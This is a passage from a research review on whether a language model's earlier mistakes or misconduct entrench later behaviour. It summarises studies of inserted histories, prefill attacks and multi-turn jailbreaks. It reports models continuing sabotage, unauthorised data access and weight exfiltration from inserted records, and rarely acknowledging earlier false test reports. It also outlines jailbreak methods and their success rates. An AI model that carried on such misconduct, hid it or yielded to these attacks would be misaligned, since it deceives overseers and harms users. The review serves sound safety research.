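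| Plain rerun | The false report, unchanged, with the later turns generated again | That the later turns changed only by chance |

A model that keeps nothing between replies cannot distinguish its own earlier words from identical words that someone else inserted in the same place. If the two versions lead to different results in the same conversation, and chance does not explain the difference, the cause must lie outside the visible text. For example, the software may have passed along hidden reasoning in only one case. Inserting a misaligned sentence is more useful in conversations where the model had behaved well, because nobody selected those conversations for misconduct.

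The safe reply is a worse baseline than the neutral one because an honest report may itself make later honesty more likely. If it does, the difference between the effects of the honest and false reports combines the benefit of the first with the harm of the second. Moving the sentence to the user's turn is also a flawed comparison, because it simultaneously changes who appears to have written the text, where it appears and what kind of reply would be natural.

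None of the studies below includes all seven conditions. They all concern ordinary errors, such as wrong sums and faulty code. These errors are common, and a program can often detect them by checking the model's output against a correct answer, so researchers have been able to run these comparisons on a large scale.

### Replacing replies in finished conversations

Li and colleagues came closest to the formula because they edited replies that the tested models had written themselves. A simulated user revealed each instruction one piece at a time. All five models scored between 0.137 and 0.224 lower than when they received the whole instruction at once, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing replies with "Acknowledged" raised scores by only 0.027 on average (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041).

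That average combines large effects in opposite directions. On tasks that required the model to call functions, replacement raised scores by 0.223 and helped all five models. On coding tasks it lowered scores by 0.133, perhaps because a model can build on an earlier draft of a program. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.149 lower with replacement across all tasks. Replacement removes good work along with bad, so a small average effect does not mean that earlier replies have little influence.

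"Acknowledged" is much shorter than a typical reply, so the shorter context alone might have helped the models. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated the word until it matched the length of each original reply. In the 264 conversations where they compared both versions, the short replacement raised scores by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068. Length made no detectable difference, though they matched word counts rather than token counts, and a long run of "Acknowledged" is unusual text.

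They also edited one reply at a time, a method they call Turn Surgery. They replaced a single earlier reply, kept everything before it, and had the model rewrite all its later replies to the recorded user messages. They repeated this for each earlier reply to see which ones mattered. In 63.7% of 237 conversations, at least one such edit improved the final score. But on average, editing improved the result at 31.5% of the positions in a conversation, left it unchanged at 57.6% and worsened it at 10.8%. A reply's distance from the final request had almost no bearing on whether editing it helped.

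The 63.7% figure applies only to failures. On pass-or-fail tasks, Li and colleagues considered only conversations where the model had succeeded when given the complete instruction but failed when given it in pieces. On the other tasks, they required a drop in score of at least 0.10. From the 977 conversations that qualified, they chose 237, taking up to eight for each combination of model and task. They made this selection before seeing the results of any edit, so they did not pick the cases where editing worked. But a conversation that ended in failure on a pass-or-fail task can only stay the same or improve, and a second attempt will sometimes succeed by luck.

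Testing about six edits per conversation makes it more likely that one will succeed by luck. If every new attempt had a 10% chance of success regardless of the edit, at least one of six independent attempts would succeed in 47% of the failed conversations. The models' settings reduced randomness but did not remove it. When Li and colleagues took the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

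To separate the effect of editing a reply from the effect of rerunning the conversation, the later turns of 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, an openly downloadable model, were generated again both with the edit and with the original reply left in place. Editing still did better, by an average of 0.085 (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.154). Of 219 edits, 57 did better than the unedited rerun, 35 did worse and 127 made no difference. Replacing all the earlier replies in the same conversations beat an unedited rerun by 0.358, but these conversations had already gone wrong, so the figure is weak evidence about conversations in general. This is the best evidence that a model's own earlier replies can cause later failures, though it comes from only 40 conversations with one fairly small model.

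Huang and colleagues looked for the same effect in real conversations between people and chatbots. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and judged that 14.3% had wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply. Most often, GPT-5.2 stuck to its previous approach after the user asked for something else. The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with filler of equal length, taken from Wikipedia or unrelated computer code, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 flagged problems in the three most common categories disappeared.

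This result is less decisive than it looks. Huang and colleagues reported no plain rerun, so some of the 96 replies might have avoided the mistake on a second attempt anyway. More importantly, a reply can hardly carry over a mistake from text that has been removed, so the judge was almost bound to find less carry-over. A better test would count all errors, including new ones. The filler was also not entirely neutral, since in one case GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies, calling them "unrelated garbage text".

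Their mathematics experiment avoids the problem with the judge because the answers were either right or wrong. On 103 word problems that a user revealed in pieces, accuracy partly recovered when they removed the model's earlier replies. The models had sometimes invented a detail early and then reasoned from it for several turns.

In a supplementary test on real conversations, Huang and colleagues replaced the logged replies with the models' own. Two of the four models did better without their own replies, although both had benefited from keeping the logged ones. The logged replies may just have been better, since they came from leading commercial models and these two models were fairly small, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that a model's own words are especially harmful.

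### The same mistake under a different label

If a false statement in the context does the same damage whoever makes it, the model's own words have no special role. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by placing wrong answers either in earlier assistant turns or in the user's message, as a suggestion. On problems about shapes in space, accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the error was in the assistant's turns and 39% when it came from the user. On coding problems, accuracy fell by 36% when the error was in the assistant's turns and 45% when it came from the user, even though the assistant's error appeared in five earlier turns and the user's only once.

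Labelling an answer as the assistant's added nothing for factual problems, but it seemed to matter for opinions. Nam and colleagues asked the models to answer yes or no to 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their staff. The models normally departed from their usual answer less than 5% of the time. This rose to 28% when an earlier assistant turn gave the opposite answer, compared with 18% when the user held that view. The label may have mattered here because these claims have no correct answer for the model to return to.

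Repetition made the damage worse. In three small open models, one earlier mistake lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 10% to 42%, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%. Much of this was copying. When seven small models saw the same wrong answer ten times on a set of hard science questions, 75% to 99% of their wrong answers matched it, compared with the third expected from choosing at random among the three wrong options. Correct answers had a similar effect. On three of five programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote exactly the same program in all 50 attempts after seeing one working solution five times.

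Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a much larger difference between the two labels. In the simplest version, the question is what 1 + 1 equals. Either the assistant's turn already contains the answer 3 and the model continues from there, or the user's message contains it and the model replies. Tsui defined the blind spot as

1 − (share corrected in the assistant's turn / share corrected in the user's turn)

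A model that corrected 80% of errors in the user's turn and 28% in its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that answer without separate reasoning was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

The two studies may disagree because they put the model in different situations. Nam and colleagues had the user ask the question again, which gives the model a chance to reconsider. Tsui had the model continue a message that already seemed complete, and the most likely next step after a complete answer is to stop. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which fits this explanation. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the assistant's label from that of the text's position, and so claims only an effect of conversational role, not of authorship.

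Both studies relied mainly on inserted errors. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, then presented them in the user's turn. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Because the models had already missed all of these mistakes, any second look could only raise the catch rate, and some of the gain may be luck. The low figure also suggests that models leave most genuine mistakes uncorrected because they do not know the right answer. Similarly, Nam and colleagues trained small models to ignore inserted errors, and the training worked on those errors but did not reliably help the models recover from their own failed attempts. In those attempts, a wrong answer is also a sign that the model finds the problem hard.

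### Errors that lead to more errors

By 2023, people on the online forum LessWrong were discussing "incorrectness cascades", the idea that a model's mistakes might lead it to make more mistakes. In the extreme version, a model never recovers from its first mistake, so a 1% chance of making one at each turn would leave 63% of conversations stuck in error after 100 turns. In an early test on GPT-3.5, which inserted up to ten wrong answers to easy questions, errors rose more gradually than that. They rose much faster when the instructions told the model to be consistent with its previous answers, as in *History Anchors*.

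Sinha and colleagues designed a cleaner test. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect at the first step. But even the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model they tested, which had 32 billion weights, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

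A turn counted as correct if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not make every later answer count as an error. Accuracy still fell as the task went on. Two possible causes were the growing length of the context and the growing number of mistakes in it.

To separate the effect of earlier errors from that of context length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which suggests that length itself reduces accuracy. As they raised the share of errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, although the context was not any longer. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

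Larger models handled long histories better. Three very large ones, including DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy also fell as the share of errors in the history rose.

Reasoning made much more difference. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training that rewards correct results may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. They also suggest that the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since the software removed their earlier reasoning and the new reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. Telling Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so results from models that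 do not may overstate the problem in current products.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in the logs of agents that had failed at more realistic tasks. They estimated that something similar occurred in roughly 20% of failures on a test of general assistants, 33% on simulated online shopping and 48% on simulated household tasks. These estimates have the same selection problem, because an agent that repeats a mistake may be following its own example or may be facing the same obstacle with the same limitations. Distinguishing the two would require rerunning the agent with the first mistake removed.

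*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026), a follow-up, shows that an error can persist in more than one way. Qwen3-8B processed a long series of records without reasoning first. For each record, it had to add two numbers, recognise any code it had seen before, and write a counter that went up by one. Without intervention, it made no mistakes with the counter in 8,000 steps. When Serval changed the counter in one of the model's own lines partway through to a value ten too high, the model went on counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs.

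Under the scoring in the running-total experiment, those later counts would be correct, because each is exactly one more than the last. The model was carrying a false value forward rather than making new mistakes more often. Similarly, an agent that has falsely reported that all the tests pass might repeat that claim in its summary, or it might begin to misreport other things as well. Both would count as entrenchment, but only the second would suggest that the model had become less honest in general.

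When Serval stated the correct count before every later message, all 20 runs dropped the false value and returned to the correct one within two steps. In a harder version, with irrelevant text before every message, the counter went wrong in 15 of 20 runs. It never went wrong when the irrelevant text came with a statement of the correct count, but it went wrong in 19 runs when neutral words of the same length replaced that statement. The experimenter's own program supplied the correct count, but a real agent would need another reliable source.

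Errors can also become more common without any earlier error to copy. Serval measured how often the model missed repeated codes or reported new ones as repeats, using only stretches in which it had so far made no mistake of any kind. The rate rose from about 0.1% of steps in the first half of the task to more than 1% in the second, on each of two computers. These figures rest on only a few errors, and the later steps included codes that the model had last seen much longer ago. Still, they show why a rise in errors over a long task is weak evidence that earlier errors caused it.

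### From errors to misconduct

These experiments support one premise of entrenchment, that a model's earlier output can make its later output worse for reasons other than length and chance. Whether misconduct behaves the same way depends partly on how general the cause is. Models may tend to continue any pattern in their context, and their repetition of correct programs suggests that the pattern need not consist of errors. The changes of opinion are even closer to misconduct, because they involve a position the model takes rather than a calculation it gets wrong.

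On the other hand, developers train models specifically to refuse harmful requests, and each new harmful request gives the model another chance to refuse. Nothing comparable happens when a model does arithmetic, which would make misconduct less likely to persist than an arithmetic error. But Tsui found that ordinary training conversations contain almost no examples of the assistant noticing its own mistake and changing course. If examples of a model stopping partway through misconduct are equally rare, a model may have learned to refuse at the outset without learning to stop once it has begun.

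The protective effect of reasoning may not carry over to misaligned behaviour either. A model can recalculate a running total from the list of words and numbers, whatever it answered before. An agent that has concealed a failed test must also decide whether to admit it, which it can't do by calculation. Reasoning might help the agent notice that its report was false, but it might also help it write a more convincing false report.

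Experiments on errors also don't test escalation or self-justification. They can't show conduct becoming more severe, because a sum that is wrong by 50 is not a worse kind of act than one that is wrong by 5. And a model may never have assessed its mistake, so leaving it uncorrected isn't evidence of self-justification.

Researchers can apply the formula directly to misconduct, but doing so requires many conversations. Suppose the rate of later misconduct is 1% after a neutral replacement and 2% with the model's own bad reply left in place. With independent samples, a researcher would need about 2,300 conversations in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. These conversations must already contain spontaneous misconduct. If it occurs in only one conversation in a hundred, the researcher would have to run about 230,000 conversations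 to find 2,300 that qualify.

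## Testing with prefilled replies and inserted histories of misconduct

Researchers can insert a harmful reply, or a record of harmful actions, into the context instead of searching for thousands of spontaneous lapses. But the results apply to a model's own misconduct only if the model responds to the inserted text much as it would to text it had generated.

### The first words of a reply

A prefill tests for an effect within a single reply. In 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues used prefills in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* to explain why safety training was so easy to get around. They compared openly downloadable chat models, such as Llama 2, with the base models from which developers had trained them. Both versions read the same harmful answers, and at each position k the researchers measured how far the two disagreed about the next token:

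Dₖ = Σ P(t | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) × ln[ P(t | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / Q(t | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ]

Here x is the request and y₁ … yₖ₋₁ is the harmful answer so far. P and Q are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model assign to a token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the two models make the same predictions, Dₖ is zero. The disagreement was concentrated in the first few tokens, which implies that safety training mainly changed how the model handles the start of a harmful answer.

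Tests with prefilled replies also supported the view that safety training had mainly taught the chat models how to begin a reply. The base models, which had no safety training, mostly refused harmful requests when the researchers started a refusal for them. The chat models often completed a harmful answer when the researchers started one, and longer openings made this more likely.

The account gives less reason to expect entrenchment across turns, because every new turn has an opening, where a refusal is most likely. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a difference in this direction, though with harmless choices such as indie or blockbuster games. They inserted an argument for the option that Claude Opus 4.5 normally rejects. The model returned to its usual preference about a third of the time when the argument was a complete earlier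 turn and the user then asked for a final answer, but less than a fifth of the time when the argument was the start of the answer the model was still writing.

Since 2024, some models have become better at changing course partway through a reply. Wang and colleagues also used 331 questions about ethics and about traits such as power-seeking and deceptiveness. They inserted the start of a line of reasoning towards an answer the model normally rejects, cutting it off mid-sentence. Opus 4.5 still rejected that answer 86.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 66.3%. These questions asked for a judgment rather than harmful help, so they don't repeat the 2024 test.

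Qi and colleagues showed with small models that training can also teach a model to recover from a harmful opening. Many providers no longer let outsiders write the opening of a model's reply. Wang and colleagues tried 75 combinations of model and provider, and only 23 reliably continued an unfinished assistant message. But anyone who runs a downloadable model can still prefill its replies, and Wang and colleagues cite research from 2026 that found such models widely vulnerable.

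### A harmful history and an instruction to be consistent

*History Anchors*, which Rodríguez Salgado released in May 2026, gives models a prior course of action, a much larger commitment than a few opening words. It has ten scenarios in each of ten fields, including healthcare, finance and cybersecurity. Each scenario lists three harmful actions that the agent has already taken. As in the leaked exam case, the agent can then report the matter and stop, refer it to a reviewer, continue as before, or do something worse. Rodríguez Salgado scored these options −10, −6, +7 and +10 for harm and hid the scores from the models.

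Each of the 17 models faced every scenario under two system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). The neutral prompt described the model as a decision-making agent and instructed it to choose one action. The other prompt added a sentence requiring it to stay consistent with the strategy in the history. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model chose either of the two harmful options.

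| Model | Neutral prompt | With the consistency instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 100% |
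| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37% | 93% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 17% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 34% | 83% |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 13% | 55% |

The neutral results for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 count against entrenchment. Each model read about three harmful acts and then chose a safe option in all 100 scenarios. Their average harm scores imply that they took the strongest remedy, reporting the matter and stopping, in 87 to 97 of them. These results are compatible with a true rate of harmful choices of up to about 3%, but they rule out a strong pull from the history alone.

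The developer's instruction to follow the history had its effect only when the history was harmful. When Rodríguez Salgado kept the instruction but replaced the three harmful acts with safe ones, GPT-4o mini chose harm 8% of the time and the other 16 models did so at most 7% of the time.

This looks more like obedience than commitment. The foot-in-the-door experiments tested whether householders would act consistently without being told to. A useful further test would describe the harmful strategy in the system prompt and leave out the history. If the models complied just as often, the history would matter only because it showed them what the developer wanted.

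Rodríguez Salgado also varied how many of the three past acts were harmful. The instruction stayed in place, and the harmful acts always came last. Gemini 3.1 Pro made harmful choices 4% of the time after an all-safe history and 100% of the time after a single harmful act. Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% after one harmful act and 98% after two. GPT-5.5 stayed at or below 3% after one and reached 76% after two. However, a mixed history displays no single strategy, so these thresholds partly reflect how each model interprets an ambiguous instruction.

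The thresholds may also be unstable. After three harmful acts, Opus 4.7 chose harm about 70% of the time in this experiment, compared with 91% in the main one. The figures for GPT-5.4 mini were 5% and 22%. Both experiments seem to have used the same histories and instruction, and Rodríguez Salgado ran each scenario only once per condition.

Under the neutral prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose harm in 76% of scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48%. These rates do not establish entrenchment, because Rodríguez Salgado never tested the neutral prompt with a safe history, and the two models might have chosen the same options after one. Gemini's 4% rate after a safe history is not a suitable baseline, because it was measured under the consistency instruction, which pushed the model towards safe conduct. Part of Gemini's high neutral rate also came from the layout of the question, since it fell to 47% when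 Rodríguez Salgado rearranged the four options. DeepSeek's fell to 42%. Under the consistency instruction, rearranging the options changed the rates by no more than seven percentage points in any of the five models retested this way.

Escalation was less common than the most striking scenarios suggest. Rodríguez Salgado writes that the models often went beyond continuing, and in the case of the discarded survey responses most of those that chose harm did pick the worst option. The average scores indicate that this case was unusual. Under the consistency instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a harmful option in all 100 scenarios and had an average score of 7.60. If e is the share of scenarios in which it escalated, then

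7(1 − e) + 10e = 7.60

which gives e = 0.20. The same arithmetic gives five escalating choices in 100 for Sonnet 4.6, and at most 24 for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4. Most of the time, these models continued at the level of harm that the last act in the history had already reached.

Small models resisted the instruction best. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that large models are better at extending patterns in their context, which makes them both better agents and easier to steer into misconduct. The result could also be because large models follow instructions more readily. But small models are not reliably safe. In a scenario where the agent has been withholding reports of an outbreak, 16 of the 17 models chose harm when given the instruction, including Haiku 4.5, a small model.

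The setting also differed considerably from an agent's real work. The past acts appeared only as a summary in the user's message, and Rodríguez Salgado switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it. Each scenario ended after one choice, so the results don't show whether a model that continued once would have done so again after seeing the consequences.

### Continuing a realistic record

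Wang and colleagues describe a more realistic test, called a misalignment-continuation evaluation, in an appendix to *Prefill Awareness*. It uses 500 invented records of agents that sabotage research, access data without permission or copy a model's weights to an unauthorised location. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the records, with tool calls, errors and recoveries. Claude Sonnet 4 judged how realistic they looked, and Gemini revised them until they passed.

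The researchers cut each record in its last quarter, just before a misaligned message. They presented the text before the cut to the tested model as its own earlier turns and had it write the next one. Claude Sonnet 4 then graded whether the new message continued the misconduct and whether it acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong.

GPT-5.2 avoided further misconduct in about 94% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 76%, and Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model, in about 58%. Release date predicted a model's score better than size did, and Wang and colleagues think Haiku 4.5 beat the larger Sonnet 4.5 because its safety training was more recent.

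Models were far less likely to acknowledge the earlier misconduct. Opus 4.5 did so in about 48% of cases, Haiku 4.5 in 38% and Sonnet 4.5 in 17%, while most models did so in under 10%. The grader counted a message as aligned if it ignored what had happened and went on with the user's legitimate task, so a model could pass while leaving sabotaged files in place and telling nobody. The coding agent in the earlier example would be doing the same if it wrote sound code from then on but never corrected the claim that all 215 tests passed.

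The evaluation has no baseline with an innocent record, so it doesn't show how often the same models would have misbehaved anyway. Wang and colleagues note that conduct this serious is hard to elicit from models, so the inserted record probably accounts for much of what the grader found. If so, the results are evidence that some models continue earlier misconduct in a substantial minority of cases, even without the developer demand for consistency used in *History Anchors*.

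Anthropic had seen something similar in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, the system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that once the model believed it had begun copying itself to an outside computer, it would generally continue. Anthropic interpreted this as excessive deference, in which the model treated its past self as a user whose wishes it should follow. On that reading, the model continues because it assumes that whoever began the task had a reason, and it need not care about having been right.

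### When a model can tell that the history is not its own

Newer models may do better on such tests because they are more inclined to return to good conduct or better at recognising misconduct. Wang and colleagues point out two less reassuring possibilities, that the models realise they are being tested or that someone else wrote the record. Most of their study concerns the latter, which they call prefill awareness.

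To measure the effect without the complication of harmful content, the researchers had GPT-5 produce 1,527 everyday choices, such as tea or coffee. They put each choice to a model in seven different wordings and kept only those where it gave the same answer every time, which left 652 for Opus 4.5. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options as part of the model's reasoning, as the opening words of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn. In the main experiment, the tested model had written this text itself, at the researchers' request, in a separate conversation.

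Detection meant that the model, when asked afterwards whether any of its earlier text came from someone else, answered correctly. Wang and colleagues report this as balanced accuracy:

(share of untouched replies it claims + share of altered replies it disowns) / 2

A model that guesses, or always gives the same answer, scores 50%. A model counted as resisting if its final position differed from the one in the inserted text, whether or not it said anything was wrong.

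Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 67.6% when the insertion was in its reasoning and argued against its usual preference. Because it never denied writing an untouched reply, this score corresponds to detecting about 35% of the insertions. It resisted 48.6% of them. Anthropic's interface did not let the researchers write Claude's hidden reasoning, so they placed the text in the visible reply and labelled it as thinking. Opus 4.5 often cited that label as its reason for suspicion, so its detection rate might have been lower with genuine hidden reasoning. The detection rate rose to about 95%, however, when the model was allowed to reason before answering the question about authorship.

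One might expect models to resist a position because they have recognised it as foreign. Yet across all models, types of insertion and directions of argument, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08. The two responded to different features of the text. When another model rephrased an insertion in its own style, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose almost fivefold, while its resistance barely changed. When an insertion argued against the model's usual preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance rose about 32-fold and the odds of detection less than twofold. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen.)

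Detection matters more in the misalignment-continuation evaluation, where Wang and colleagues also asked the models who had written the earlier messages. In 88% of cases, Opus 4.5 said it had not written them. If a model more readily abandons a course of action when it attributes it to someone else, the evaluation will overstate how safely the model would behave after its own misconduct.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model stops 95% of the time when it takes the record for someone else's work and 60% of the time when it takes the record for its own. If it disowns 88% of inserted records, the evaluation will find that it stops in

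0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.60 ≈ 91%

of cases. After genuine misconduct that it took for its own, it would stop in only 60%. The psychological theories raise the same concern, since self-perception, dissonance and commitment all predict little effect from an act that someone else performed. If models resembled people in this respect, experiments with recognisably foreign text would miss most of the entrenchment they were looking for.

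The size of the distortion is uncertain, partly because the 88% figure has no control. Wang and colleagues had no records of serious misconduct by Opus 4.5 itself, and the model might have denied producing those too. Its successor, Opus 4.6, denied producing most of the coding work it had done successfully. Some other models were more likely to claim coding work as their own when it had succeeded. A model's answer to "did you write this?" can therefore reflect its opinion of the work as much as any ability to recognise who wrote it.

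The questions about ethics and power-seeking also suggest that a model can reject inserted text without saying that someone else wrote it. Opus 4.5 resisted the inserted answers far more often on these questions than on everyday choices, but its balanced accuracy fell to 52.7%, close to guessing. Almost none of its replies attributed the text to someone else. The model either objected that the question was leading or treated the inserted answer as its own mistake, once saying that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree". This is how a model should respond after a real lapse, and it did not depend on detecting the insertion.

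In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues made the insertions harder to spot by showing the model five of its own ordinary answers to imitate when it wrote the inserted text. Opus 4.5 detected 6% of the insertions placed in its reasoning, down from 34%, and none of those in its opening words or earlier turns. Its resistance also fell, but by less. For everyday preferences, a more convincing forgery therefore makes a model somewhat easier to steer, though most of its resistance remains. Nobody has shown that this also holds for an agent partway through an act of sabotage.

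Models also seldom mention unprompted that a turn has been altered. Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the change, and they did so rarely. A model that says nothing might still suspect a change and behave differently because of it.

Testing software can accidentally give a model clues that it did not write a message. When Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, reloaded saved conversations, it could attach hidden tags to messages that GPT-5.2 had written. People reading the transcripts could not see the tags, but the tested model, Opus 4.5, could, and it cited them as evidence that the messages were not its own. Removing the tags changed its attribution rate on ordinary chats by 24 percentage points. Researchers who compare a model's own text with inserted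 text therefore have to check exactly what the software sends, because they may otherwise mistake an effect of formatting for an effect of authorship.

### Prefill tests in system cards

Developers run related tests before they release a model and publish some of the results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) draws on about 4,100 sessions in which one model probes another in simulated situations and a third scores what happens. One score, "full-turn prefill susceptibility", measures how badly the tested model behaves after the probing model has inserted complete harmful turns written as if by the tested model.

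Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Opus 5, but less susceptible than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Progress has not been steady. Anthropic had earlier reported that Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6, despite doing better on most other measures of alignment. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so the September figures are for the previous generation.

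The score shows which models behave worse after harmful insertions, but isolating the effect of the insertions would require running the same sessions without them. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly worse than Opus 5, and better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, on misaligned behaviour overall. The ranking for prefill susceptibility might therefore reflect how readily each model misbehaves in general. Anthropic advises using scores from these sessions mainly to compare models, because the absolute scores depend on which situations the investigators set up.

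The September card also says that Anthropic starts some sessions from real records of its staff's work with Claude, including ones where an earlier model behaved recklessly. Anthropic uses these records sparingly, in part because they differ from what a newer model would write. The misconduct in them is real, but it is still inserted history for the newer model because an earlier model produced it.

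OpenAI faces the same problem. Wang and colleagues list its GPT-5.5 system card among the documents that rely on prefill tests, and they describe evaluations that replay conversations written by other models.

Anthropic distinguishes inserting a complete turn from the "more powerful" technique of leaving an unfinished turn for the model to complete. It stopped accepting unfinished turns from the public after version 4.5, which closes off an easy form of misuse but also limits independent research. The Claude models in Wang and colleagues' experiment on everyday choices were all from the 4.5 generation. Outside researchers can still insert complete earlier turns into conversations with newer models. But they need special access or results from Anthropic to learn how those models continue a harmful opening, and the susceptibility score in the September card covers only complete turns.

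## What multi-turn jailbreaks show, and what else could explain them

A multi-turn jailbreak is a series of user messages that leads a model to give help it would refuse if asked directly. In most of these conversations the model writes every reply itself, which avoids the main weakness of prefills and inserted histories. But the user's messages also change from turn to turn, so a successful jailbreak does not show whether the model's own earlier replies contributed.

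In *Foot-In-The-Door*, Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that makes gradually more harmful requests. Across seven models, including GPT-4o, it succeeded on an average of 94% of the 100 harmful requests in a standard test set. The researchers attribute this to the foot-in-the-door effect, in which each small act of compliance makes the next, larger one more likely. They call this process "self-corruption". In people, the effect is weak on average and the evidence comes mostly from requests to support good causes, so the analogy alone lends this explanation little support.

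Weng and colleagues also graded the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The average rose from 2.32 at the first of twelve steps to 4.23 at the last. The attack made each request more harmful than the one before, so this rise is not evidence of escalation in the sense defined earlier. Weng and colleagues call their analysis of self-corruption preliminary.

At least four explanations fit the success of these attacks, and more than one may be true.

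| Explanation | Why later requests succeed more often | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | The model has already complied, and reads that it has | Replace the replies and keep the user's messages |
| The user's framing | Earlier messages make the final request look legitimate | Keep the framing and remove the replies |
| The attacker's adaptation | The attacker learns from each reply what to ask next | Compare adapted messages with a script fixed in advance |
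| The number of tries | A longer conversation offers more chances to succeed | Give single-message attacks as many chances |

Only the explanation in the first row is entrenchment.

### The number of tries

If each try succeeds with probability p, and no try affects any other, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try is independent, a request that works 12% of the time will work at least once in five tries 47% of the time. Someone comparing the two figures might wrongly conclude that the earlier turns had made the model more likely to comply.

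In *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attacker that revised its messages after each reply succeeded 35% of the time in a single turn and 86% of the time within five. The paper takes this as a sign that long interactions erode a model's defences. But five independent tries at 35% each would succeed at least once 88% of the time, so these two figures are not evidence of erosion.

Tries within one conversation are not independent, however. In *SoK*, a review of 45 attack methods, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters. They made the same harmful requests in three ways: directly, by repeating a refused request with slight rewording, and by escalating gradually towards the request, as Weng and colleagues did. The last column of the table applies the formula above to the rate for direct requests, with five tries as an illustration.

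| Model | Direct request | Repeated request | Gradual escalation | Five independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 23% |

Repeating a request raised the success rate by only two to six percentage points, far less than if each try were independent. One likely reason is that GPT-4o is more willing to grant some requests than others. If it always granted 12% of them and never granted the rest, repeating a request would not help. Another is that the earlier refusals presumably stayed in the conversation and may have encouraged more refusals.

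Asking more often therefore cannot explain the much higher success of gradual escalation. But in the escalating conversations, the user built up to the request instead of repeating it, and the model's earlier turns contained answers instead of refusals. The experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered.

*MultiBreak* (2026) allows only one attempt at each harmful goal, either a single message or a whole conversation, so that neither format benefits from extra tries. Conversations still exposed more failures than single messages. But the single messages came from a different attack program, so their wording may also have been weaker.

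Some attacks also depend more than others on the number of tries. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five published attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with budgets of up to 50 exchanges with the model and then with at most ten. One of the attacks, ActorBreaker, can start again from a new angle when it fails. Its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 64.8% to 30.8% with the smaller budget, while the foot-in-the-door attack's rate fell only from 86.8% to 79.3%.

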